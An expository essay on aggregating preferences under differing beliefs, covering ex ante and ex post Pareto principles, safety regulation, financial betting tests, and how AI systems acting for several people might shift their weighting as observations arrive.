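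Redescribing the outcomes can reverse the verdict even if the planner has no unusual beliefs of its own. In an example from Hild, Jeffrey and Risse's *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi* (2008), the group averages its members' probabilities and adds up their utilities. Alice and Bob must either both have dessert or both go without. Going without is worth 0 to each. Dessert, treated as a single outcome, is worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob, so the group values it at 12.

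They know that dessert will be ice cream or pie. Alice values ice cream at −16 and pie at 16, and she thinks pie is three times as likely, so her expected utility from dessert is again 8. Bob values ice cream at 16 and pie at −32, and he thinks ice cream is three times as likely, so his is again 4. But the group gives each dessert a probability of one half. The summed utilities are 0 for ice cream and −16 for pie, so the group's expected utility from dessert is now −8, and the group should go without dessert.

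The ice cream, in turn, may be chocolate or vanilla. Chocolate is worth 68 to Alice and −136 to Bob, while vanilla is worth −100 to Alice and 320 to Bob. Alice thinks the two flavours equally likely, and Bob thinks chocolate twice as likely as vanilla, so their values for ice cream don't change. The group's average probabilities are 5/16 for chocolate, 3/16 for vanilla and 1/2 for pie, and its total is

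(5/16)(−68) + (3/16)(220) + (1/2)(−16) = 12.

Hild and his co-authors say that one can continue such a sequence for as long as one likes, and that the problem can arise for any ex post rule that respects the ex post Pareto principle. An ex post planner can answer the impossibility theorems of Mongin and of Hylland and Zeckhauser by giving up the ex ante principle, but that does not help here because this problem does not depend on the ex ante principle.

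A single person does not face this problem. Member 1's 10 is already an average over the more detailed outcomes, weighted by member 1's own probabilities, so recalculating it from those outcomes gives 10 again. A planner who adds up the members' expected utilities avoids the problem for the same reason. Hild's *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* finds that every Pareto optimal ex post rule is unstable as outcomes are described in more detail. Ex ante rules are stable as long as the group's ranking of two options depends only on the members' attitudes to those two.

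### One set of probabilities throughout

The planner in the first table changes whose probabilities it uses from row to row. In the first row, it uses the members' probabilities for both the weather and the market. In the second, it uses its own for the weather and the members' for the market. It uses its own for both only in the third.

A planner who believes the market has a 70% chance should therefore value the harvest at 14, not 10, to whoever gets it. The Pareto principle, restated with the planner's probabilities, requires the planner to use that estimate throughout, and plan A is then worth 14 under all three descriptions. The same correction works for dessert. With the group's own probabilities for the flavours, ice cream is worth (5/8)(−68) + (3/8)(220) = 40 to the group instead of 0, and dessert is worth 12 however finely one describes it.

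Hild and his co-authors accept this in principle. The ex post rule adds up utilities, but Alice's and Bob's figures for ice cream are averages over chocolate and vanilla, which are not strictly utilities, so the rule never applied to them. The reversals would stop if the planner worked with "ultimate states", which specify everything anyone might care about, including births, deaths, wars, football scores and the weather on every future day. But they think nobody could do this, and conclude that ex post aggregation "looks like a pipe dream".

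Their chapter quotes Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* (1968), which advises a decision-maker whose expert panel disagrees to keep probabilities and utilities separate and to compromise "at the primitive levels of disagreement". This advice is good only if a primitive level exists, meaning one at which the utilities contain no further beliefs.

### Small worlds

Savage had a related worry about his own theory. Nobody can consider every possible state and consequence at once, so people work with simplified models, which he called *small worlds*. Something treated as a consequence in a small world is an uncertain prospect in a larger one.

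*The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild, 2001) gives the example of directors deciding whether to build a factory in Europe. Their first model contains only the options of building and not building. A second adds a rise or fall in the exchange rate, so that "owning a factory in Europe" becomes a gamble on the currency. A third might add the size of the change or the future of the European stock market. The extra detail also brings new options, such as hedging against the exchange rate, which the first model could not represent.

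Mongin and Pivato call the argument "troubling" and connect it with Savage's worry. As they present it, the line between final consequences and uncertain prospects is only a convention, so the ex post Pareto principle is just the ex ante principle arbitrarily restricted to the prospects we call outcomes. They reply, without trying to refute the argument, that it favours the ex ante criterion if the ex post criterion is the only alternative, but may favour a compromise if compromises are also available.

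This reply suits their Theorem 1, where ex ante intuitions fit naturally, because the planner adds up expected utilities that don't change with the level of detail. It is less helpful for Theorem 2, where the planner takes the members' utilities for each payoff as given, so a hidden disagreement about the market could still reverse the planner's ranking.

The planner in Theorem 2 needs a fine enough description of the outcomes, but it need not list ultimate states. The description is fine enough if the planner agrees with each member about any uncertainty left within that member's outcomes. If the planner also gave the export market an even chance, splitting the harvest into 20 or nothing would leave its value at 10. The description can omit uncertainty that doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

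Small disagreements may not matter either. If plan A scores 10 and the alternative scores 12, a hidden disagreement changes the decision only if it raises the planner's estimate of the harvest above 12. The planner can ask the members what they are assuming when they value a harvest at 10, and look for assumptions it disagrees with enough to make that difference. It may still miss one, but so may a person making a private decision.

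The endless reversals also need special conditions. Suppose that utilities stay within fixed limits and that the planner assigns zero probability to anything a member considers impossible, even in a description with infinitely many details. A standard theorem about how estimates settle as information grows then implies that the planner's total for each plan converges. Its ranking of two plans therefore eventually stops changing, unless their totals converge to the same value. The examples avoid this convergence by raising the stakes, from 10 to 20 to 40 for the harvest and from 16 to 320 for Bob's ice cream.

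The condition about impossibility is more demanding than it looks. Suppose a member believes that each summer in an endless run has an independent 80% chance of rain, while the planner believes the chance is 50%. The member is then certain that the long-run share of wet summers will be 80%, which the planner rules out because she is certain it will be 50%. Even where the total must settle eventually, the planner cannot tell whether the next detail will be the last one that matters.

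The objection therefore makes the ex post criterion harder to apply, but doesn't show that it is incoherent. The planner can't infer the members' utilities directly from their preferences between outcomes. It has to work out which beliefs those preferences depend on, and people may not see the result as a correction of their beliefs. For example, some of the people of L may treasure their old way of life partly because they expect it to keep families together. If the planner doubts this and gives tradition less value, it can say that it has corrected only a factual mistake, but the people of L may well see the change as an attack on their values.

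### Who are the members?

The ex ante side also has a problem with descriptions, but of people instead of outcomes. Mahtani first argued in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) that how good a policy's prospects are for a person can depend on how one picks that person out. The idea goes back to Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, without knowing that both were the planet Venus, so a Greek could believe something about Hesperus without believing it about Phosphorus.

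The same can happen with people. In Mahtani's *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor, Penelope, has one dose of medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda. She can give the full dose, worth 10, to the patient who arrives first, or split it between them, which is worth 4 to each.

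| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The figures are expected utilities, calculated with Penelope's probabilities. Alice and Belinda are the same two people as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, but first come, first served is better for both when they are identified by first name and for only one when they are identified by surname.

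Plan A can work the same way. If everyone gives E a probability of 0.5, both members have better prospects under plan A than with 4.9 each. But if we call the farmer whose land suits the weather "the lucky farmer" and the other "the unlucky farmer", plan A is worth 10 to the lucky farmer and nothing to the unlucky one.

Mahtani argues that we can't dismiss "the lucky farmer" as an artificial label and count only ordinary names, because a planner can easily turn the label into a name by deciding to call the lucky farmer Frank. Requiring names to pick out the same person in every state doesn't help either. Someone who doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair needs a state in which they are different people, so the two names can't both pass the test. The planner could also know far more about Frank than about member 1. In her view, choosing one set of names as the right one would itself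 be a moral decision, and the principle was supposed to work without one.

She considers two ways to complete the principle. The permissive one counts a policy as better for everyone if it is better for everyone under at least one set of names. This is almost the same as comparing totals. Suppose one policy gives member 1 a sure 9 and member 2 nothing, while another gives each a sure 4. The planner has tossed a fair coin but not looked at it. Let "Frank" be member 1 if it landed on heads and member 2 if tails, and let "Fred" be the other person. The first policy is then worth 4.5 each to Frank and Fred, so it counts as better for everyone, although member 2 is certain to get nothing.

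Mahtani prefers the strict reading, on which a policy must be better under every set of names. Plan A then no longer counts as better for everyone than 4.9 each, so a planner who rejects it out of concern for equality does not violate the principle. But plan F always gives both members the same amount, so names make no difference. The square-root planner who, at even odds, turns it down for 4.9 each violates even the strict principle.

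The strict reading also fails to protect private gambles. In one of her cases, Martha can take a coin flip that gives her 9 on heads and nothing on tails, instead of a sure 4, while Neil has 15 whatever happens. The gamble is better for Martha and no worse for Neil. But the person who is Neil if the coin lands on heads and Martha if it lands on tails has prospects worth 7.5 if Martha gambles and 9.5 if she doesn't.

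Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, thinks this makes the principle too weak. Suppose splitting a dose would barely help either patient, so the doctor tosses a coin for it instead. The toss gives both patients better prospects, which seems a good reason to use it. But if we call the eventual winner Ms Lucky and the loser Ms Unlucky, the toss is worse for Ms Unlucky than even a tiny share of the medicine, so the strict principle no longer supports it. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees the principle then settles fewer cases than people expect, but says we cannot return to the old version because it is incoherent.

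That reply is strongest against principles that use the planner's own probabilities, as hers does. The ex ante principle in its usual form depends on what the members themselves prefer, and each of them thinks of the person affected as "me", so Penelope doesn't have to choose names for them. If Ms Smith knows that she came first, she will prefer first come, first served, and if Ms Jones knows that she is late, she will prefer to split the dose. If neither knows, both will prefer first come, first served. So the puzzle applies most directly to the restated Pareto principle, which an ex post planner might adopt to show that it still cares about each person's prospects.

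Redescribing the outcomes does not affect the ex post criterion itself. If Alice and Ms Smith are the same person, Alice gets whatever Ms Smith gets, and the total for first come, first served is 10 under either pair of names. A planner who weighs the members equally and uses its own probabilities throughout therefore avoids both problems.

The reversals and the naming puzzle both involve a label that hides some uncertainty. "A good harvest" doesn't specify what will happen in the export market, and "Ms Smith" doesn't specify which patient has arrived. But the reversals require the planner and the members to disagree about probabilities, whereas the naming puzzle arises even when everyone agrees about them. A detailed enough description ends the reversals, if the planner can find one. More detail doesn't end the naming puzzle while any uncertainty remains, because every coin that the planner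 has tossed but not yet seen can define another pair of names.

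## What follows for safety regulation and financial markets?

When a government regulates a hazard, it has to assign the hazard a probability, and the public often assigns a different one. In 1992 the economist Paul Portney imagined a town called Happyville, where people are afraid of their drinking water although experts consider it safe. The town's director of environmental protection has to decide whether to build the treatment plant that the residents want.

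### Fear of safe water

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two kinds of director. A *populist* maximises welfare calculated from the residents' beliefs, while a *paternalist* uses the director's own. They find that even the paternalist may build the plant, because residents change their behaviour in response to regulation.

Suppose, for example, that residents refuse to drink untreated tap water and each spend $300 a year on bottled water instead. They still wash in tap water, and would each pay another $250 a year to avoid the illness they expect from it. The populist therefore values the plant at $550 per resident each year. The paternalist expects no illness but knows that residents will stop buying bottled water once the plant is running, and so values it at $300. Both directors build the plant if it costs $200 per resident each year, but only the populist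 builds it if it costs $400.

Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ*, point out that members of the public also disagree among themselves. If only a third of Happyville buys bottled water, the plant saves $100 per resident, so the paternalist rejects it even at a cost of $200.

So far the paternalist has counted what residents do out of fear, but not the fear itself. Suppose the worry costs each resident the equivalent of $150 a year in lost sleep and peace of mind. An ex post planner has good reason to count this, since residents lose the sleep whether or not the water is safe. The plant is then worth $450 to the paternalist, who builds it even at a cost of $400. The planner still shouldn't count the $250 of illness, because it doesn't expect the illness to happen. If residents are surveyed on what they would pay for clean water, their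 answers will combine the value of avoiding the worry with the value of avoiding the illness.

Counting fear also gives the planner a motive to deceive people. A sham plant that cost $20 would end the worry and the spending on bottled water just as well as a real one. Hammond worried that a planner who relies on people's expectations would want to manipulate those expectations, and the ex post planner has the same motive once beliefs affect how people live. If honest reassurance worked, it would be cheaper than a real plant. Building the plant could make matters worse by convincing people that the water had been dangerous.

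The director's judgment may be flawed too. Brookings' *Behavioral public choice* warns that policymakers can also have behavioural biases. It gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which weighs losses more heavily than gains and so delays drugs that could help patients. The case for paternalism in Happyville depends on the experts' evidence rather than the director's position.

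### A bet that destroys a pillow

In financial markets, a regulator often has no expert consensus to rely on. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, look for judgments that it can make without one. They start with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what is inside a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure that it is artificial. Whoever is right wins $100 from the other, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner must pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain

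0.9 × (100 − 50) − 0.1 × 100 = $35.

Both want the bet, but together they are certain to lose $50, the price of a pillow. If they enjoy betting, the fun may be worth that much to them, and one can ask them. If each bets only because he expects to win, at least one of them is overconfident, and a planner can tell that the bet wastes money without knowing which one.

Brunnermeier and colleagues turn this into a *belief-neutral* test. The planner considers each member's probabilities and every weighted average of them. One option is better than another if it gives at least as much expected welfare under all of these probabilities, and more under at least one. If the planner weights the bettors' welfare equally, the pillow bet fails the test because the $100 only changes hands, while the $50 is lost whatever the filling is.

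In the running example, averages of the members' beliefs give values of p(E) from 0.2 to 0.8. With equal weights, plan A scores 10 throughout this range and the safe plan scores 12, so plan A fails. Plan B scores 9 + 5p(E), which rises from 10 to 13, so it is worse than the safe plan at some probabilities in the range and better at others. A planner that uses a single probability always reaches a verdict on plan B. Under the belief-neutral test, a regulator with no clear verdict should not intervene in the market.

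The test is based on the argument that each person's gain, even by their own beliefs, comes with a larger loss to someone else. Member 1 expects to gain 2 from plan A, but should also expect member 2 to lose 4. Member 2 expects the reverse. Under plan B, member 1 expects to gain 5.2 and member 2 to lose 4.2, a net gain of 1. Member 2 expects to gain 1.2 and member 1 to lose 3.2, a net loss of 2. The members therefore agree that plan A reduces the total, but disagree about plan B.

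With a weight of three quarters on member 1, plan A beats the safe plan at some of these probabilities, so the test no longer decides between them. A second version of the test uses no weights and checks whether, for each probability in the range, some alternative would be better for everybody. Suppose the planner can divide the safe plan's 12 units as it likes. If p(E) is 0.8, plan A is worth 8 to member 1 and 2 to member 2, so both would do better with 9 and 3. If p(E) is 0.2, both would do better with 3 and 9. For each probability in the range, some division is better for both members than plan A, but no single division is better across the whole range, so the planner can know that plan A is wasteful without knowing which division should replace it.

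The test can be inconclusive even when the stakes are high. In another version of the story, Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would benefit society by $100. The bet then loses $35 on average by Joe's probabilities and gains $85 by Bob's. It is worthwhile if the chance of poison is above one third, but a belief-neutral planner has agreed not to judge whether it is.

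### Drivers and savers

The same approach can support safety rules when people are too optimistic about themselves. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of drivers who know the average accident rate but think accidents happen to others. Suppose two drivers each put their own risk of a crash at 2% and the other's at 18%. Wearing a seat belt causes 5 units of inconvenience and prevents 100 units of harm in a crash. Each driver expects their own belt to prevent only 2 units of harm, so neither buckles up and both oppose a seat-belt law. But they agree that the two risks add up to 20%. Under either driver's beliefs, or any average of them, two belts prevent 20 units of expected harm and cause 10 units of inconvenience. The planner can therefore overrule both drivers without deciding which is safer.

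This works because the drivers agree about the average and the average is right. If both put everybody's risk at 2%, the planner would expect two belts to save only 4 and would reject the law, even if the true risk were 10%. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their test can miss mistakes that everyone shares. In Happyville its result would match the frightened residents' view, unless the planner added the experts' probability to the range, which they would allow. With that probability added, and if the planner ignores the cost of fear, the plant is worth between $300 and $550 per resident, so it passes at a cost of $200, fails at $600 and gets no verdict at $400.

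Nielsen's *Rational Overconfidence and Social Security* uses a related argument to defend compulsory pensions, and introduces it with a fairy tale. A king has three sons, each certain that a princess will choose him. Her father will marry her to the suitor she likes best and feed the others to a dragon. All three sons want to go. If the king lets them, one will marry and two will die. If he sends only one, that son will marry and nobody will die, whichever son he sends, so the king doesn't need to know whom the princess prefers.

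Savers are in a similar position if each believes they can predict when the economy will do well. Their forecasts may contradict one another even if they all fit the same long-run record, so some people will save too little and others too much. Nielsen's government evaluates pension policy with the long-run frequencies, which everyone accepts, and requires a minimum level of saving. Since it can't realistically impose a maximum, it does nothing for those who save too much. This planner uses one set of probabilities, but takes them from a public record rather than its own forecast.

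### Trades that a shared belief could justify

Gilboa and colleagues take a more cautious approach in their paper on betting, which tries to separate bets from useful trades between people who happen to disagree. In their example of a bet, Ann and Bill each wager a dollar on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the price will be above $100 a barrel, and Bill thinks the chance is one third, so each expects to get back $1.33. In their example of a useful trade, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 30%, but he will provide the million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million.

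Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill do, but their deal doesn't depend on it. Barry gains on average at any chance of success above one sixth, and Agnes gains at any chance above zero. Their deal satisfies *no-betting Pareto dominance*, which has two conditions:

- Everyone whom the trade affects prefers it, using their own probabilities.
- There is at least one set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it if they all held it.

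Nobody has to believe the shared probabilities, so a regulator can check the second condition without knowing what the traders think. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a pure bet cannot satisfy it. Suppose people who dislike risk, or are neutral about it, start with incomes that are the same in every state and then trade money between states. Each person gains under the shared probabilities only if the trade raises their average income. But the trade leaves the group's total income unchanged in every state, so their averages cannot all rise.

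Plans A and B also fail, since no single probability makes either of them better than the safe plan for both members. Another theorem of Gilboa and colleagues shows that such a probability exists exactly when, for every choice of weights on the members, the plan has a higher weighted score than the alternative in at least one state. With a weight of 1 on each member, plan B meets this condition, because it scores 14 against the safe plan's 12 if E occurs. With weights of 0.4 on member 1 and 0.6 on member 2, it scores 5.6 if E occurs and 5.4 if not, while the safe plan scores 6 either way. A planner using those weights could reject plan B without judging how likely E is.

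A plan that fails this test is not necessarily worse than the alternative. The safe plan does not dominate plan A either, because both members prefer plan A. For the same reason, the planner cannot rank the pillow bet against not betting, although the bet fails the belief-neutral test. Gilboa and colleagues are deliberately cautious here. They want to remove the Pareto argument for betting, and they take no position on whether governments should prohibit it.

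The second condition can also be too easy to meet. In one of their examples, Abigail and Bart have 2 units each and can invest them in a project that returns (3, 0) in the first state, (0, 3) in the second and (4, 4) in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The project meets the condition because both would want it if they thought all three states equally likely. But both are certain that the third state won't happen, and without it the project is a bet that loses them one unit in total. Qu's stricter rule requires the shared probabilities to match whatever the members already agree on, so it excludes the project.

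Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the condition might be too strict for people who do not have a single probability for each event. Suppose two people hold plan A's payoffs, do not know how likely E is, and judge each option by the worst probability for them between 0.2 and 0.8. Each values their share of plan A at 2 and would exchange it for a certain 4.9. No single probability makes that exchange better for both, so it fails the condition even though it would free both of them from risk.

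### What unrestricted markets can cost

Both tests show that a trade can be harmful, but they don't measure how much harm such trades do. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) estimate the harm in a simulated economy with two groups whose total income never changes. Each year one group receives two thirds of the income and the other one third. The groups can trade claims that pay out only if a particular group gets the larger share. If both groups knew the true odds, which are even in the main example, they would insure each other completely and each consume half the income.

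Suppose the first group knows the odds, but the second believes its chance of a bad year is 55%. The second group then buys too many claims that pay out in its bad years, and on average it loses money on them. Over a hundred years, its consumption falls from 49.3% to 43.2% of total income on an average path, and in the long run it falls to zero. The group expects to end up with everything and attributes its losses to bad luck. The mistake harms it as much as a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption would.

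Blume and colleagues then compare market rules by the worst case:

W = the lowest true expected welfare of any group, over all the beliefs and true odds that the planner considers possible.

The planner doesn't claim to know the true odds, but calculates welfare as an ex post planner would, treating each candidate set of odds as true in turn. The table shows how much each restriction improves the worst case compared with unrestricted trade, expressed as a permanent increase in consumption. The groups' beliefs range from 45% to 55%.

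| Restriction | True odds are even | True odds between 45% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary bonds, no claims on particular states | 6% | 22% |
| Borrowing limit of two years' average income | 3% | 20% |
| Tax on transactions | 3% | 14% |

These large effects describe the worst cases, and unrestricted markets do better if everybody's beliefs lie within a percentage point of the truth. With even odds, bonds alone are better for both groups only where the groups disagree strongly. For more than half of the possible pairs of beliefs, one group gains from the restriction and the other loses. Nobody in this economy produces anything, so a borrowing limit cannot stop anyone from starting a business. Blume and colleagues call the absence of such incentive effects the most important limitation of their analysis. The simulation is a good reason to limit how much people can lose by betting on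 their beliefs, but the percentages can't be used to predict what a real restriction would achieve.

### Can a regulator recognise a bet?

In the same simulation, the best borrowing limit is 36% of a year's average income. With correct beliefs, the groups would need to borrow 33% of that income to insure themselves. A regulator who set the limit slightly too low would therefore block useful insurance. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, doubts that regulators can separate speculation from insurance in practice.

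Duffie's main difficulty is that beliefs and needs can produce the same trades. Suppose a trader values a claim that pays one dollar in a wet year at 0.8 and a claim that pays one dollar in a dry year at 0.2. The trader may think a wet year is 80% likely and need money equally in wet and dry years. But someone who thinks a wet year is 50% likely and needs money four times as much in wet years would value the claims identically, since 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The first trader is speculating and the second is buying insurance, but they make the same choices. Duffie also asks why a regulator should treat speculation and insurance differently, since he regards both probabilities and utilities as reflections of personal taste.

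Regulators can use evidence other than trades, though, such as what people say they expect or whether a trader owns land that floods. Brunnermeier and colleagues mention investors who buy shares in their own employer or in closely related companies and tend to lose money on them. Someone who wanted insurance would avoid those shares, and someone with inside knowledge should make a profit, so mistaken beliefs are the most likely explanation. Such reasoning can support a rule for a whole class of trades, but it will rarely establish why a particular person made a trade, especially on an anonymous exchange.

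A single trade can also combine insurance with a bet. Suppose one farmer earns 8 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, another earns the reverse, and each values income at its square root. If whoever earns more each year gives the other 3 units, both are sure of 5. But the first farmer is convinced that the year will be dry and the second that it will be wet, so they agree on 5 units instead. The first then has 3 in a wet year and 7 in a dry one, and the second has the reverse. At even odds, each still has a higher expected value than with no trade (2.19 against 2.12), so the swap satisfies no-betting dominance. If they had first swapped 3 units and then another 2, the second swap would have failed the test because it is a pure bet. A planner who weights the farmers equally can avoid this problem by comparing the sum of their values under each arrangement. In either kind of weather, the sum is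 4.24 without trade, 4.38 after the 5-unit swap and 4.47 after the 3-unit swap, so a rule that stopped the farmers at 3 units would be best.

Speculation also benefits other people. Dealers who buy from anyone in a hurry to sell are speculating, and Duffie expects US regulators to struggle to distinguish this from the speculation that Congress has banned banks from doing. Speculators also pay for research that affects prices, which helps others decide which projects to fund. But when prices reveal what the best-informed traders know, everyone else learns it for free, so too few people pay for research. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that disagreement can offset this by giving people another reason to do it. A planner has its own reason to care about this research, because the market it is thinking of closing may be one of its best sources of probabilities.

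### Three conditions that rule out regulation

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that any regulation of such trades will be inconsistent. They propose three conditions for a regulator who knows nothing about the true probabilities, and consider only trades that everyone involved wants:

- It allows any trade among people who share the same beliefs.
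- If it allows several unrelated trades of this kind, it also allows them all together.
- If it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows each of them alone.

Only a regulator who allows every such trade can meet all three conditions. The proof adds two people to the oil bet, Cai and Djal, who dislike risk and have very uneven incomes.

| | Income if oil is dear, cheap | Chance that oil is dear | Income after trading |
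|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 1 | 2/3 | 2, 0 |
| Bill | 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0, 2 |
| Cai | 2, 0.1 | 2/3 | 1, 1.1 |
| Djal | 0.1, 2 | 1/3 | 1.1, 1 |

Ann can insure Cai by giving up a dollar when oil is cheap in return for one when it is expensive. They have the same beliefs, so the regulator allows this. For the same reason, it lets Bill insure Djal, and by the second condition it allows both trades together. But the four would end up with the same incomes if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. By the third condition, the regulator must allow Ann and Bill's bet even when Cai and Djal are not there. The general proof extends this to any trade by giving each trader an imaginary partner who has the same beliefs and needs the opposite trade.

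No-betting dominance violates the second condition, because no shared probability makes the four-person package better for both Ann and Bill. Crès and Tvede regard this condition as the contentious one and defend it with an example from religion. Believers and unbelievers live side by side, and no single probability that God exists could justify both ways of life, but hardly anyone thinks the state should intervene. The pillow bet, however, is objectionable because each man expects to gain at the other's expense. The religious example lacks this feature, since a believer's prayers do not harm the unbeliever.

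The third condition seems the easiest to give up. With all four people present, Ann and Bill take on risks that Cai and Djal want to shed. If Cai and Djal leave, the insurance disappears and only the bet remains, so a regulator has a good reason to change its verdict. An ex post planner that adds up utilities with one fixed set of probabilities also violates this condition, since a gain of 5 from one trade can outweigh a loss of 2 from another. The planner meets the second condition, because two gains always add up to a gain. It violates the first whenever it rejects a trade between people who agree with each other but not with the planner.

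A regulator could instead judge each trade separately, by who trades with whom. Crès and Tvede object that people would then waste time looking for partners who help them get around the rules. That is a real drawback, and the regulator would also sometimes treat identical final incomes differently. In this example, though, Ann has to find somebody like Cai, who shares her beliefs and wants to get rid of the risk she wants to take, so she gets around the rule by replacing a bet with a trade that insures him.

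## What should an AI do when it acts for people with different beliefs?

An AI system that acts for several people can itself settle bets between them by favouring whoever turns out to be right, whereas a regulator can only permit or forbid such bets.

Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a system must do this for its policy to be *Pareto optimal*. A policy determines what the system does after every possible series of observations. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another, when each member judges policies by their own utilities and probabilities.

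In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from equal halves.

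A robot that keeps fixed weights on Alice and Bob cannot offer this deal. If one weight is more than twice the other, the person with the larger weight always gets the whole cake. If the larger weight is less than twice the smaller, the robot always cuts the cake in half.

### How the weights move

Each policy gives a pair of expected utilities, U₁ and U₂. The system can also choose between policies at random, so the possible pairs form a region with no dents in its edge. Every Pareto optimal pair is then the best one for some choice of starting weights w₁ and w₂, which means that the policy maximises

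w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂

Now let h be a series of observations. Let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that member i gave h in advance, given the system's actions, and let Uᵢ(h) be the utility that member i would expect after h. Since Uᵢ is the average of Uᵢ(h) with weights Pᵢ(h), the policy maximises

Σₕ [w₁·P₁(h)·U₁(h) + w₂·P₂(h)·U₂(h)]

The system's actions after h affect only the bracket for h, so it has to maximize that bracket. It therefore acts as if member i's weight were wᵢ·Pᵢ(h), the starting weight multiplied by the probability that member assigned to the observations. This is the belief-dependent weight in Mongin and Pivato's Theorem 1, applied to a state that the system observes piece by piece.

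Suppose member 1 gives each coming summer an 80% chance of being wet, member 2 gives it 20%, and both treat the summers as independent.

| Summers observed | Weight on member 1 | Weight on member 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| One wet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| Two wet | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| Two wet, one dry | 0.128 | 0.032 | 4 to 1 |

If the members had the same beliefs, the ratio would never move, and the system would follow Harsanyi's theorem.

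Critch's proof uses the fact that the arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule. He imagines a hidden coin with two outcomes. Either the world works as member 1 believes and member 1's utilities are the right ones to pursue, or the same holds for member 2. A Pareto optimal system acts as if it were learning how this coin landed. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction and that it mixes "is" with "ought". A wet summer is evidence about the weather, not about whose welfare matters more, but the system treats it as evidence about both.

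In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small system of this kind that moves around a grid. Member 1 wants it to reach one square and believes that every step succeeds. Member 2 wants it to reach another square and believes that the ground is slippery, so that one step in five goes astray. When the ground was not slippery, the system first headed for member 2's square. It turned towards member 1's square after eight successful steps in a row, which member 2 had thought only about 17% likely. On slippery ground, the first step went astray. Member 1 had thought this impossible, so member 1's weight fell to zero permanently.

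### Fixed weights and the system's own estimate

A system that follows the ex post criterion keeps the weights fixed and uses its own best estimate for everyone. With equal weights, it cuts the cake in half whatever colour it expects, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth only 30. The cake bet has the same structure as plan A.

The ex post system uses the weather to revise its forecast, while the other system also uses it to revise how much each member's welfare counts. Each member expects the change in weights to favor them. Member 1 starts with half the total weight and will have 80% after a wet summer or 20% after a dry one. Because member 1 thinks a wet summer is 80% likely, they expect an average share of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Member 2 also expects 68%, but the two shares must add up to 100%, so the members cannot both be right.

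The weights may not even reward good forecasting. Suppose wet and dry summers are equally likely, so neither member forecasts better than the other. Over sixteen summers, there is a 45% chance of at least ten wet ones or at least ten dry ones. A split of ten to six gives one member 4⁴ = 256 times the other's weight, purely by luck. This seems unfair to the unlucky member, even though both agreed to it in advance.

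The ex post system has a different weakness, because everyone depends on its estimate. Suppose both members correctly give E, the ten wet summers, a probability of 0.8, but the system gives it 0.2. Plan F pays both members only if E occurs, and at the correct probability it is worth 16 in total. The system's error leads it to choose the safe plan, which is worth only 12, and both members are worse off in expectation.

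A system with shifting weights has no estimate of its own, so it cannot make this mistake, but it does adopt the members' mistakes. If both put E at 0.8 and the true chance is 0.5, it chooses plan F, which is worth only 10 at the true chance. The weights don't help, because both members predicted equally badly. But when the members disagree, a bad forecast mainly hurts the member who made it. The choice between the two systems therefore depends partly on whose forecasts are better.

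### How accurate are AI forecasts?

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, on the same questions. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots score

100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / professionals' probability of yes)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied, and a score of −20 means the bots gave the correct answer a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how the average score has changed.

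| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten bots. A planner who consults AI forecasters should therefore choose them by their records instead of averaging as many as possible.

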